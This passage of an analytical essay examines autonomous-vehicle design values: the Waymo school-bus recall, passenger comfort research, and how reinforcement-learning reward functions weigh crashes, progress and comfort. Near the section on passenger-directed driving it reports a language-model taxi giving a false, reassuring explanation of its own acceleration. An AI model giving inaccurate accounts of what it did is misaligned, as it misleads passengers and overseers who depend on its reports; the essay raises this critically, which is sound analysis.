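NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the autumn incidents to a software change rather than a failure to see the buses or their lights. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car already yielding to a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and move on to clear the way.

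The failure therefore had two causes, either of which would have been harmless alone. The software wrongly predicted that a bus with its stop arm out was trying to leave, and it ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped. The instruction to make way for buses had been in the software for some time before the new predictions exposed the problem. The remedy Waymo describes changes the ranking, so that the car no longer prioritises getting out of the way over remaining stopped for a school bus.

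The car could have served every design value by staying where it was, because the bus was not moving and nobody needed the car to move, so this was not a true value conflict. The competing goal was courtesy to other vehicles, which is a good thing to build into a car. Waymo had not decided that its passengers' time mattered more than children's safety. But the engineers had ranked two rules without foreseeing a case in which the order mattered, and when the car made a mistaken prediction, that ranking led it to drive illegally beside children. Calling this only a perception failure would leave out the ranking, which Waymo says it repaired.

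The January 12 incident had a different cause. The car stopped correctly, but its software could not confidently identify what it had detected, so it requested help from a person, who gave the wrong answer. This was mainly a failure of perception by both the software and the person, but the design also allowed one mistaken answer to send the car past a stop arm. A wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by a minute or so, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child, so a cautious design would have required a second opinion or kept the car still until the bus moved off. The case is also a warning for Germany's system, which relies on a remote human to approve the manoeuvres that software should not decide alone.

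The recall report doesn't explain all the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between September 25 and November 14, but the Austin district alone had counted 20 by December 1. If both count citations the same way, at least eight of Austin's had another cause. NHTSA's new query is meant to establish what caused the incidents after the remedy.

No car hit anyone in the incidents that Waymo attributed to the defect, and the company stressed that the sensors for detecting people kept working while its cars passed the buses. But on the road-safety test, the argument that a car with such good sensors may sometimes pass a stopped school bus is weak, because a child hidden by the bus is hidden from most sensors too, and waiting usually takes less than a minute. The five human drivers who passed the Austin bus on January 12 are evidence that people treat even this rule as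 flexible, but they don't help Waymo's case, because hardly anyone would want software to copy them.

People at Waymo made the clearest value choice in this case when they kept its cars on the road during school runs after the district had asked for a pause. They knew that the cars had been passing stopped buses and could not yet be sure that every cause had been fixed. A pause would have meant fewer rides for Waymo and left some passengers to find another way to travel, perhaps in a car with a worse driver. Continuing to operate exposed the children waiting for the bus to the risk that the fix was incomplete.

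## Comfort: whose, and at what price

As a design value, comfort means that people feel at ease with the way a car moves. A passenger reading a phone while a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus might have found the ride comfortable in this sense. Comfort includes physical smoothness, freedom from motion sickness, and feeling safe, and a ride can have one of these without the others. A long series of gentle bends may be smooth and still make a passenger ill, while a car that drives smoothly very close to a truck is frightening.

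Feeling safe also differs from being safe. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, interviewed 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute drive around Delft in what they believed was a self-driving van. A human was driving it from behind a partition, and screens showed the passengers the road. Sixteen passengers mentioned the distance the van kept from other road users. Several felt reassured by the "safety driver" they thought was supervising. One thought the van was safer than a human driver because its cameras saw everything.

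### How hard a push people tolerate

Engineers usually measure smoothness by acceleration, either along the road (longitudinal) or sideways (lateral), and by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) tested how these relate to what people feel. Each of 23 participants sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a moving platform, and received 136 short pushes. They rated their discomfort after every push and later matched their numerical ratings to words. For each word, the table gives the typical upper limit of peak acceleration in m/s².

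| Rating | Forward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 1.87 |

An international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 22179, allows braking at 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed, and gives no evidence for these values. Participants in a study by de Winkel and colleagues rated much gentler braking "terrible". They tolerated less acceleration sideways, where a seat gives little support. The vibration standard ISO 2631 accounted for about 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, compared with 75% for a model fitted to each person, in which peak acceleration mattered most.

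On average, participants found pushes with higher jerk slightly more comfortable, even though many planners penalise jerk. This is probably because the higher-jerk pushes were shorter. If acceleration rises and falls as a sine wave with peak A and frequency f, the peak jerk is 2πfA. With A at 1 m/s², a push with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³ lasts 1.6 seconds, and one with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³ lasts 0.8 seconds. Some participants said the short pushes were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. Higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 people, increased it for six and made no clear difference to the other five. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain these differences, so a car could not use them to predict a passenger's preference.

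The participants were university staff and students with an average age of 29, and they couldn't see a push coming. The platform could move only about half a metre each way, which ruled out long, steady acceleration. The thresholds are a reasonable starting point for a planner, but they don't cover a 40-minute ride.

### Car sickness and slower driving

Long rides can also cause motion sickness, which is usually explained as a conflict between the senses. A passenger who is reading sees a page that stays still while the inner ear senses every bend. Researchers measure the symptoms on the 11-point MISC scale, where 0 means no problems, 6 is the start of nausea and 10 is vomiting. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving*, cite an estimate that 6–10% of American adults would often, usually or always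 feel some sickness in fully automated vehicles. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* cites a survey of 4,479 people in five countries, in which 46% had been motion sick in the past five years. Kotian, Pool and Happee (2025), in *Personalizing motion sickness models*, argue that remedies have to be tailored to the individual because people differ so much.

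Motion sickness builds up over a trip, and slow swaying causes it more than sharp jolts do. *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction* (Certosini, Capitani and Annicchiarico, 2020) reports that vomiting is most common when the motion repeats about every six seconds. The paper simulates a car on 120 km of Italian motorway, much of it winding through mountains, and compares cost functions that trade travel time against sickness.

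| What the planner minimised | Travel time | Predicted share of people who vomit |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 58 min | 31.7% |
| Time and jerk | 67–68 min | 38.6–43.7% |
| Time and acceleration | 71 min | 21.3% |
| Time and predicted sickness | 72 min | 17.7% |

Penalising jerk made the trip slower and more sickening. The version in the last row multiplied the sickness penalty by how ill the passenger was already likely to be, so the car drove fast at first and slowed in the bends once sickness had built up.

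The predicted rates look too high. It is hard to believe that a third of people would vomit on one motorway drive when fewer than half report any motion sickness in five years, although the fastest version did allow acceleration of up to 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²). The ranking of the methods is more believable than the percentages. If the percentages are right, the gentlest drive in the table takes each passenger almost 14 minutes longer and prevents vomiting in 14 people out of 100. That is about 98 minutes of passengers' time for each person spared, which seems too long for a car full of people who rarely get sick but well worth it for someone who always does. Drivers stuck behind the car on a mountain road would also lose time, without any benefit.

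### Gentle braking in an emergency

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². At 2 m/s², which most people already find very unpleasant, it needs 48 metres. A comfort limit that applied in every situation would therefore make some collisions unavoidable.

A penalty on hard braking can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose the comfort penalty is the square of the deceleration, so braking at 8 m/s² incurs a penalty of 64 and braking at 4 m/s² incurs 16. Suppose also that the harder stop lowers the chance of hitting a pedestrian by one percentage point. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, braking hard lowers the expected collision penalty by 10 but adds 48 for discomfort, so the car brakes gently. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000, the reduction is 100 and the car brakes hard. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) warn in *A Review of Reward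 Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that penalties on hard braking may conflict with safety, though nine of the designs they reviewed leave comfort out.

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of strict limits on acceleration and jerk. They trained driving policies on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 10,000 others. With no limits, 0.48% of the simulated cars collided and 98.7% reached their goal. With limits at the extremes of human driving, 1.65% collided and 96.9% reached their goal. With limits suited to ordinary seated passengers, 2.27% collided and 92.7% reached their goal.

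The first collision rate, for driving without limits, is misleadingly low because the simulator let cars switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second, and some of the manoeuvres that avoided collisions were physically implausible. The comparison between the two sets of limits is more useful, since human drivers can do everything that either set allows. Tightening the limits raised collisions by more than a third. Rothenhäusler and colleagues still prefer limits to penalties, because a penalty never completely rules out a manoeuvre that passengers would find unacceptable, and because an operator can choose looser limits. These are good reasons to use loose limits, but they don't justify keeping tight limits in place when someone steps into the road.

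The obvious remedy is to consider comfort in ordinary driving and ignore it when the car predicts a collision. Passengers would probably accept this. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Carlowitz and colleagues (2024) in which people generally preferred gentle braking but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. The remedy depends on accurate predictions, however, because a car that often predicts collisions wrongly will jolt its passengers unnecessarily.

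### The cyclist's comfort

As the Delft experts pointed out, people outside the car have an interest in comfort too. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist and can move either half a metre or two metres to the side. If the sideways acceleration follows a sine wave, its peak is 2π × distance / time². Over three seconds, the half-metre shift peaks at 0.35 m/s² and the two-metre shift at 1.40. By the thresholds above, the passenger would call the narrow pass "good" and the wide one "bad", so a planner that scores only the passenger's smoothness will choose the pass that frightens the cyclist. (Both manoeuvres last a little longer than the pushes in the experiment, so the labels are approximate.)

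Starting the shift earlier removes much of the conflict. Moving over two metres in six seconds also peaks at 0.35 m/s² of lateral acceleration. At 30 mph this takes about 80 metres of road, which the car may not have if the cyclist comes into view around a bend. Passengers may prefer the wider pass once they look up, since many of the Delft interviewees cared about distance from other road users. The conflict is mainly between the cyclist's sense of safety and the smoothness of the passenger's ride.

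A planner can account for a cyclist's comfort only if someone quantifies it. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) use the distance between car and cyclist and how long the car has followed closely. Drawing on earlier studies of cyclists and drivers, they treat anything under 8 metres as too close and assume that a cyclist tolerates it for 5 seconds. They assume that the driver gets impatient after 10 seconds within 12 metres of the bicycle. In their simulation, a car that stayed behind the cyclist took 35 seconds to reach its goal. When the car could replan if its behaviour served someone's interests badly, it crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, and arrived in 18 seconds. The driver's impatience triggered the pass, but passing also ended the cyclist's discomfort at being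 followed.

The time measure is useful while the car is following the cyclist, but the distance measure works less well during the pass. The cyclist's score drops by about 18% for each metre inside the 8-metre threshold, so passing at 1.5 metres scores about 0.27 and passing at half a metre about 0.22. Most cyclists would feel a much larger difference between those two passes. The gap to the side needs its own threshold, and the measure should also include the passing vehicle's speed, since a bus passing at walking pace is much less alarming than one passing at 40 mph.

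### Fast, comfortable or stop

If passengers differ so much, the car could let them choose how it drives. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated taxi that does this. A language model turns a spoken request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop". Once the passenger confirms, the car switches to a driving policy trained with a matching reward function.

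| Part of the reward | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of the limit | × 3 | × 1.5 |
| Human-like following distance | × 3 | × 1.5 |
| Jerk | ignored | minus jerk² |
| Time to collision under 2 seconds | same penalty | same penalty |
| Speeding, or running a red light | −10 | −10 |
| Collision | −50 | −50 |

Under "stop", the car gets 2 points for standing still, loses 50 for keeping its speed or accelerating, and gets nothing while it brakes.

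Braoui and colleagues tested each policy in 25 runs on a road with one lane in each direction, traffic lights and pedestrian crossings, and the car had no collisions. It averaged 4.5 m/s in fast mode and 4.4 in comfort mode, a difference of only about 2.5%, because lights and other cars limit speed in city traffic. However, the average time gap to the car in front grew from 3.0 seconds to 6.4. If every car drove that way, a lane that could carry 1,200 vehicles an hour would carry about 565, and the passenger's comfort would delay the people queuing behind.

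Even when the safety penalties are fixed, passengers can still gain speed by making other people less safe. The penalty of 10 for running a red light equals the full speed reward earned in about seven seconds in comfort mode, but in only about three seconds in fast mode. A second system has the same weakness. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, let a car learn how much each of three simulated passengers cared about speed, sickness and acceleration, and kept the weight on collision risk constant. In the final tests, the shortest time to collision on a drive averaged between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds for "Alice", who cared only about speed, and between 3.8 and 4.5 seconds for "Bob", who also cared about comfort. Nobody crashed, but Alice's preference for speed reduced the safety margin for other drivers.

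Personal weights can also suit the passenger badly. "Zoey" was content until her sickness score reached 1 and miserable after that. When she was highly prone to sickness, the learned weights made the car drive slightly faster, and in one of four test drives her score stayed above 1 for nearly eight seconds. Zoey needed a limit that kept her score from exceeding 1, but a weight only sets how strongly the car avoids sickness.

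A car should grant a passenger's request when only the passenger bears the downside, such as taking bends more slowly on an empty road. It should refuse to speed or to pass a cyclist more closely because that puts other people at risk, which is also an objection to Tesla's fast profiles. Requests that only delay others fall in between. A passenger who feels ill has a good claim to a slower ride, but a car with a long queue behind it could pull over now and then to let people by.

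"Stop" is the hardest request. The passenger may be having a heart attack, or may just want to get out at the next corner. The reward for stopping doesn't depend on where the car stops, so it doesn't discourage stopping in the middle of a junction. A car should never ignore the request, but it should normally choose the nearest safe place and tell the passenger where that is. It also has to recognise the request. The language model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly, but it mistook one request to stop for a request to drive more carefully. The confirmation question would let the passenger correct this, but it would take a few seconds, so a stop button would be better.

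The taxi also gives a reason when it can't do what the passenger asked, such as a traffic light ahead. In one explanation, it said it was accelerating to "smoothly merge with traffic" on a road with nothing to merge into. A reassuring explanation may make the passenger more comfortable even if it is false, which is a reason to check explanations against what the car did.

### Should comfort always come last?

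Counting comfort only when nothing else is at stake is convincing when the choice is between a jolt and a broken leg, but much less so in everyday driving. Two trajectories almost never tie exactly on travel time, so a car that always put mobility before comfort would brake harshly at every red light to save half a second. Some people might argue that comfort is still a mere preference, because an injury is a harm and a traffic law binds everyone, while a jolt is only unpleasant. But a passenger who vomits from motion sickness, or can't work for the rest of the morning, has suffered a harm, even if a minor one.

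The more ambitious reply is that comfort decides whether people use these cars at all. Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold, in *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, list comfort and trust as factors that make people more willing to accept shared automated vehicles. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, scaring passengers away could lead to more deaths. Suppose a rougher driving style prevented 2% of a robotaxi fleet's injury crashes but sent 1% of its passengers back to their own cars. At the injury-crash rates Waymo has published for its cars and for human drivers, the style would prevent 1.4 injury crashes per 100 million miles and add 3.2.

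The result depends on the invented 1%, and on those passengers driving themselves instead of taking a bus. A company could use this argument to defend almost any comfort its customers enjoy, so it should have to show that riders leave, for example by comparing repeat bookings after rough and smooth rides. Even then, the argument supports smoother driving on ordinary trips and hardly applies to emergencies. Most passengers will rarely experience an emergency stop, so gentler ones would win few customers, and a pedestrian in front of the car needs it to brake as hard as possible.

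## Reward functions: what driving software is trained to value

Developers choose the weights that determine how much a jolt to a passenger counts against an injury to a pedestrian. Companies seldom publish these weights, but researchers do, mostly in papers on reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The reward function scores each fraction of a second of driving, and training favours the behaviour with the highest total score. If the function omits comfort, training does not discourage a rough ride.

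### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For their 2021 study, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and closely examined the reward functions in 10 of them. Only one of those 10 described its learning problem in full, so the team had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

In one check, Knox and colleagues compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash. They could calculate both scores for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and excluding it leaves six out of eight.

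The reward function that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point for every metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' account, it subtracts 2 points for ending up entirely in the opposite lane but only 0.00002 points for a collision that destroys the car, the equivalent of a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501 and a parked car scores 0.

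All nine reward functions score a completed trip higher than a crash, so they favor finishing safely when the car can do so. When it can't, a crash can score higher than waiting. In a design for city driving by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), the car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which also ends the drive. If a van blocks the lane for the rest of the drive and more than ten seconds remain, the car loses more points by waiting behind the van than by running into it.

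### How safe driving must be to beat parking

Checking that a reward function ranks a crash below parking is a weak test. A stricter test is to find the crash rate above which the function favours leaving the car parked.

Let S be the score for a successful trip, P the score for staying parked, and C the score for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. If the car succeeds with probability p, the expected score for driving is pS + (1 − p)C. Driving and parking are equally good when

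pS + (1 − p)C = P

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = (P − C) / (S − P)

The left side is the number of successful trips for each crash. A successful trip covers the full distance L, and a trip that ends in a crash covers half of it, so the distance per crash at this indifference point is

L × [(P − C) / (S − P) + ½]

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, success earns 100 points, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −1,000. Then (P − C) / (S − P) is 1,000 / 100 = 10, and the break-even distance between crashes is 10 × 10.5 = 105 km. According to this formula, a car should drive if it averages more than 105 km between crashes and stay parked if it averages less. These rewards would let a taxi that drives 105 km a day crash daily, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for arriving.

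Other choices move the threshold too.

| Trip length | Success | Parked | Crash | Distance per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 100 | 0 | −1,000 | 105 km |
| 10 km | 100 | −50 | −1,000 | 68 km |
| 1 km | 100 | 0 | −1,000 | 10.5 km |
| 10 km | 100 | 0 | −8,000,000 | about 800,000 km |

Many designers penalise a car for standing still to get it moving, but this also weakens the formula's deterrent against crashes. Shortening the trip while keeping the same reward for arriving has the same effect. The target in the last row, 800,000 km, is about twice the distance that Waymo estimates human drivers cover per injury crash in the areas where it operates. Reaching that target takes a crash penalty of about 8 million.

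Only two of the nine functions scored parking above the crash and so had an indifference point of this kind. The stricter one, from a system called LeTS-Drive, subtracts 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) points for a collision, with speed in metres per second. At the car's average speed, roughly walking pace, that is about 2,300 points, while a successful trip loses only about 31. But the trips were only 40 metres long, and the car also lost 120 points if it stayed still until time ran out, so the indifference point is one crash per 1.02 km. For the other function, written for crossing junctions with a blocked view, it is one crash per 110 metres.

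For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for American drivers from police reports. Even under the LeTS-Drive function, the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would count as acceptable. The estimate is rough because police never hear about many minor crashes, while a simulator counts every one. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for any of these functions to set a reasonable safety standard.

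Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit for everything a reward function measures, which makes it easier to judge a crash penalty of 8 million points against a reward of 100 for a trip. If a 10 km trip is worth $20, each point is worth 20 cents and the crash penalty is $1.6 million. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at $11.6 million when it weighed small reductions in risk. Few crashes kill anyone, so a penalty of $1.6 million per crash is cautious but not unreasonable.

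In practice, such penalties can stop the car from learning. An untrained car crashes constantly, so if each crash subtracts 8 million points, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A low penalty is reasonable as a training aid, but if the designer never raises it, the final policy will have been trained with a penalty that understates how bad a crash is.

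### Weights found by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained the car, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they liked the result.

Tuning the weights by trial and error is natural, but the final values depend on the learning algorithm, the simulator and the length of each test run. Designers may have chosen a weight of 5 on progress, for example, only because the car sat still at 4. It would give them too much credit, and perhaps too much blame, to treat these weights as their considered view about time and injury.

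Thirteen of the 19 functions also contained reward shaping, which gives points for driving in a way that usually leads to good results, rather than for the results themselves. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping the steering straight. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can also discourage good driving. For example, a car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason to stay in its lane even when that keeps it close to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some methods add shaping without changing which behaviour scores best, but none of the eight closely examined papers with shaping reported using one or separately stated the car's ultimate goal.

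Knox and colleagues also warn about counting the same harm twice. If a reward function penalises both collisions and repair bills, it counts damage to the car twice but an injury to a pedestrian only once.

Mobility and legality are both hard to score. An obvious measure of mobility, the share of the route completed, gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. For legality, the difficulty is that penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours in court and occasionally time in prison, with no agreed way to add them together.

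### What the usual formulas leave out

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms of published reward functions into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, which closely match the four design values.

| Category | Common terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A fixed penalty for any collision | A scrape costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed |
| Safety | A penalty when time to collision falls below a threshold | Someone has to choose the threshold |
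| Progress | Points for speed or distance in each step | The car can earn them while driving away from its destination |
| Comfort | Penalties for acceleration, jerk or sharp steering | They ignore how tolerance differs between passengers |
| Traffic rules | Points for staying in lane, penalties for speeding | They cover very little of the traffic code |

The review cites 13 designs with a comfort term and nine without one. It covers traffic law less fully. Five designs reward staying in lane and four penalise speeding, but only one rewards respecting the right of way. None treats the speed limit as a firm limit; the penalty grows as the car goes faster. None can relax a rule for a good reason, such as letting the car cross a solid line to avoid a collision. Most of these reward functions would not teach a car how to respond to a stopped school bus.

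Thirteen of the designs add their terms together without weights. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this expresses no priority among the objectives and treats safety as equal to progress. The problem is worse than that, because the priorities then depend on the units used for each term, without anyone having to decide on them.

A 2018 reward function by Liang and colleagues, one of those Knox and colleagues examined, gives the car points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car receives 600 points a second, so it makes up for the collision penalty in 0.17 seconds of driving. With speed in metres per second, it would receive about 167 points a second and need 0.6 seconds. This seemingly technical change of unit would make a collision count 3.6 times as much relative to speed.

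Researchers set the weights by hand in nine other designs. This makes the choice visible, but the weights may suit one kind of road and fail on another. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, as a better starting point.

### Reward functions since 2025

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that most researchers still combine objectives in a weighted sum, and that learning tends to favour whichever term produces the largest numbers. Reward shaping is also still common, and they defend it as effective for now, provided designers examine its side effects. For example, a car that earns steady points for keeping to the lane centre and avoids any risk of a collision can end up following a slow vehicle indefinitely.

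The survey also cautions against adding a reward term for every desirable quality, since many terms are hard to tune and can give the learner conflicting incentives. Its main example of a simpler design is CaRL, which mostly rewards completing the route. Serious infractions end the drive, and others multiply the reward by a factor below one. A car could make up for a fixed 10-point penalty for running a red light by earning enough reward elsewhere, but if the violation halves the reward, the penalty grows with the reward available. CaRL could be trained on far more simulated driving than earlier planners of this type.

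Several recent designs show how much the contents of reward functions still vary. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, who also wrote the 2024 review, proposed their own function in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025). It adds a penalty for driving too close to others, using the safe-gap formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a car partly inside its own learned simulation of the road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) rewards speed only while the car keeps safe gaps. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) trains a car to follow the one in front. The table also includes the comfort mode of the simulated taxi that Braoui and colleagues built to take spoken requests.

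| Design | Safety | Legality | Mobility | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | Collisions, leaving the road, closeness to others | Speed limit, red lights | Progress, arrival, target speed | Acceleration, jerk, steering |
| Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026 | Collisions, leaving the road | None | Distance, speed, arrival | None |
| Yan and colleagues, 2026 | Safe gaps | None apart from safe gaps | Speed | None |
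| Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | Time to collision, collisions | Speed limit | Gap to the car in front | Jerk |
| Braoui and colleagues, 2026 | Time to collision, collisions | Speed limit, red lights | Speed, following distance | Jerk |

All five designs reward safety and mobility in some form, and three also include comfort and at least one specific traffic law. Kumar and colleagues also reward fuel economy, which the 2024 review found in none of the designs it covered. Five designs are too few to represent the field, but they refute the claim that researchers care only about safety and efficiency.

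Safety and efficiency carry most of the weight in some well-known formulas. Time to collision and progress together account for 62.5% of the weighted part of the nuPlan benchmark's score. They account for 86% of the weighted part of the Mosaic planner's score, which has no term for the speed limit.

None of the five designs in the table has a term for frightening a cyclist, and none directly counts the delay to drivers stuck behind the car, though the following-distance terms come close. The designs omit most of the interests that the Delft experts attributed to people outside the car, other than not being hit.

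### Heavy weights that don't control the car

A value can appear in a reward function, even with a large weight, and still have little effect on how the car drives. The 2025 design by Abouelazm and colleagues shows this clearly because they trained the same car with three versions of the reward.

In each step, the car earns up to 1 point for progress and loses 1 for breaking a traffic rule. Driving style, meaning lane position and a steady target speed, has a weight of 0.25. Comfort has a weight of 0.0625, so even the roughest driving loses only a sixteenth of the points that full-speed progress earns. Events that end the drive carry much larger rewards and penalties. The car earns up to 50 points for arriving, loses 50 for leaving the road, and loses 25 to 50 for a collision, depending on speed.

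The researchers tested the cars at simulated junctions without traffic lights, at three levels of traffic. The table shows averages across the three levels. All three versions apparently had the same rewards and penalties for ending a drive.

| Other terms in the reward | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 53% | 19% | 27% |
| The same, plus driving style and comfort | 51% | 0.1% | 49% |
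| The same, plus closeness to others | 30% | 10% | 61% |

The first car collided in more than half of its drives, even though the penalty for a collision was at least 25 times the largest reward possible in a single step. This was probably because the penalty came only at the moment of impact, which gave the car little information about which earlier decision had caused the collision. A small penalty for getting too close comes early enough for the car to learn from it.

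Likewise, the first car drove off the road in 19% of its drives despite a penalty of 50 for doing so. Adding the minor terms, including one for lane position with an effective weight of only 0.125, almost eliminated the problem. The lane-position term is the kind of hint that Knox and colleagues warn about, but here it kept the car on the road almost always, which the large penalty hadn't done.

Adding the closeness penalty then reduced collisions by 21 percentage points, or about 42% in relative terms. But the car also left the road more often, probably because it was steering away from other vehicles, and this offset nearly half the gain. Even the best version collided in three drives out of ten, so the experiment is more useful for comparing reward functions than for showing that any of them trains a safe driver.

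A reward function can also penalise collisions heavily and still favour driving when crashes are frequent. Counting only the end-of-drive rewards, success scores 50, a full-speed crash −50 and parking 0, so driving scores higher on average than parking if the car completes more than half of its trips. The design by Li, Cao and colleagues has a similar problem. It gives 1 point per unit of forward distance and deducts 40 for a crash, so on any trip longer than 80 units, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. If those units are metres, the formula fails the check on trips of little more than 80 metres. Knox and colleagues' 2021 criticism evidently still applies to some new work.

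But their check can also be too harsh, because the reward function may be only part of the design. The published formula of Yan and colleagues rewards the car with its speed divided by its target speed when its gaps are safe, and with 0 otherwise. It contains no penalty for a crash, although the paper mentions a collision sensor that assigns one. Under this formula alone, a car that drove well and crashed halfway would outscore a parked one. However, safety is handled largely outside the reward, by a table that, during both training and driving, blocks any unsafe choice among speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lanes. If the gap in front is too short, for example, the car may not speed up or hold its speed.

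The table contains value judgements that do not appear in the reward function. When the gaps in front and behind are both too short and the next lane is also unsafe, the only permitted choice is to hold speed. The table rules out slowing down, which would protect the people in front but endanger those behind.

A reward term's name can also be misleading. Kumar and colleagues' efficiency term gives the highest reward when the gap to the car in front equals a standstill distance plus speed × T, where T is a time gap the designers choose. At 20 metres per second, raising T from one second to two adds 20 metres to the gap. In their simulations, a lane carried 1,773 vehicles an hour when 60% of the cars used a one-second gap and the rest used longer ones. When 60% used a two-second gap and the rest used shorter ones, it carried 1,508, or 15% fewer. The trade-off between safety and other people's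 journeys thus depends heavily on T, a setting inside the efficiency term, and changing the weights would adjust it only indirectly.

The comfort term takes the fourth root of jerk as a share of its maximum, so a jerk at 1% of the maximum incurs 32% of the full penalty, and one at 10% incurs 56%. This strongly discourages small, harmless adjustments and distinguishes poorly between a firm stop and a violent one. Above 50 km/h, the car travelled about 29% farther per unit of fuel than a standard model of human driving. But the researchers did not compare it with the same car trained without the fuel term, so the term may not be the cause of the improvement.

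### Rewards learned from people

Designers can infer weights from human behaviour instead of choosing them by hand. Aurora uses recordings of expert drivers, and other researchers use votes on pairs of trajectories. Knox and colleagues point out that these methods have traditionally learned only the weights, so someone still has to choose what to measure. If they leave out the cyclist's comfort, for example, the method can't learn a weight for it, even from recordings of considerate driving.

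Recordings of human driving are least informative about the collision penalty, the most important weight in the reward function. Careful drivers almost never crash, so a penalty of 100,000 would explain their caution about as well as one of 8 million. The recordings show much more precisely how drivers trade a smoother ride against saving a few seconds, because drivers make that trade at every junction.

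A related weakness of votes is that they measure how widely people agree rather than how much is at stake. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the odds of people preferring one trajectory to another are e raised to the difference between the trajectories' rewards. In the Motional study, 29 of 34 annotators preferred hitting a vehicle to hitting a pedestrian. Taken alone, that vote implies a reward difference of ln(29/5) = 1.76. In another pair, 33 of 34 preferred a car that drove much more slowly near pedestrians, which implies a difference of ln(33/1) = 3.50. The model would therefore treat the second choice as about twice as important as the first. More annotators would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this mismatch between agreement and stakes.

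Some researchers now use AI models in place of some of the human judges. Li, Jin and colleagues describe one system in which a language model writes the reward function and revises it based on the training results, and another that learns from comparisons made with the help of a model that interprets images and text. A third approach uses a predicted benchmark score as the reward, so the people who set the benchmark's weights also set the car's. These methods save a great deal of labour, but they make it harder to find out whose judgement a car is following, and the models are not themselves affected by how cars drive on any particular street.

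Learned reward functions need checking at least as much as handwritten ones, and Knox and colleagues' tests work on both. A designer can use a learned function to score the crash and the parked car and see which scores higher.

### Do research rewards describe the cars on the road?

Companies could fairly reply that these formulas are research prototypes. Many come from academic groups that were testing a learning method, and a low crash penalty in a simulator hurts nobody. Robotaxis also have other protections. Waymo, for instance, checks each proposed trajectory in a separate layer, so its cars' behaviour doesn't depend on a reward function alone.

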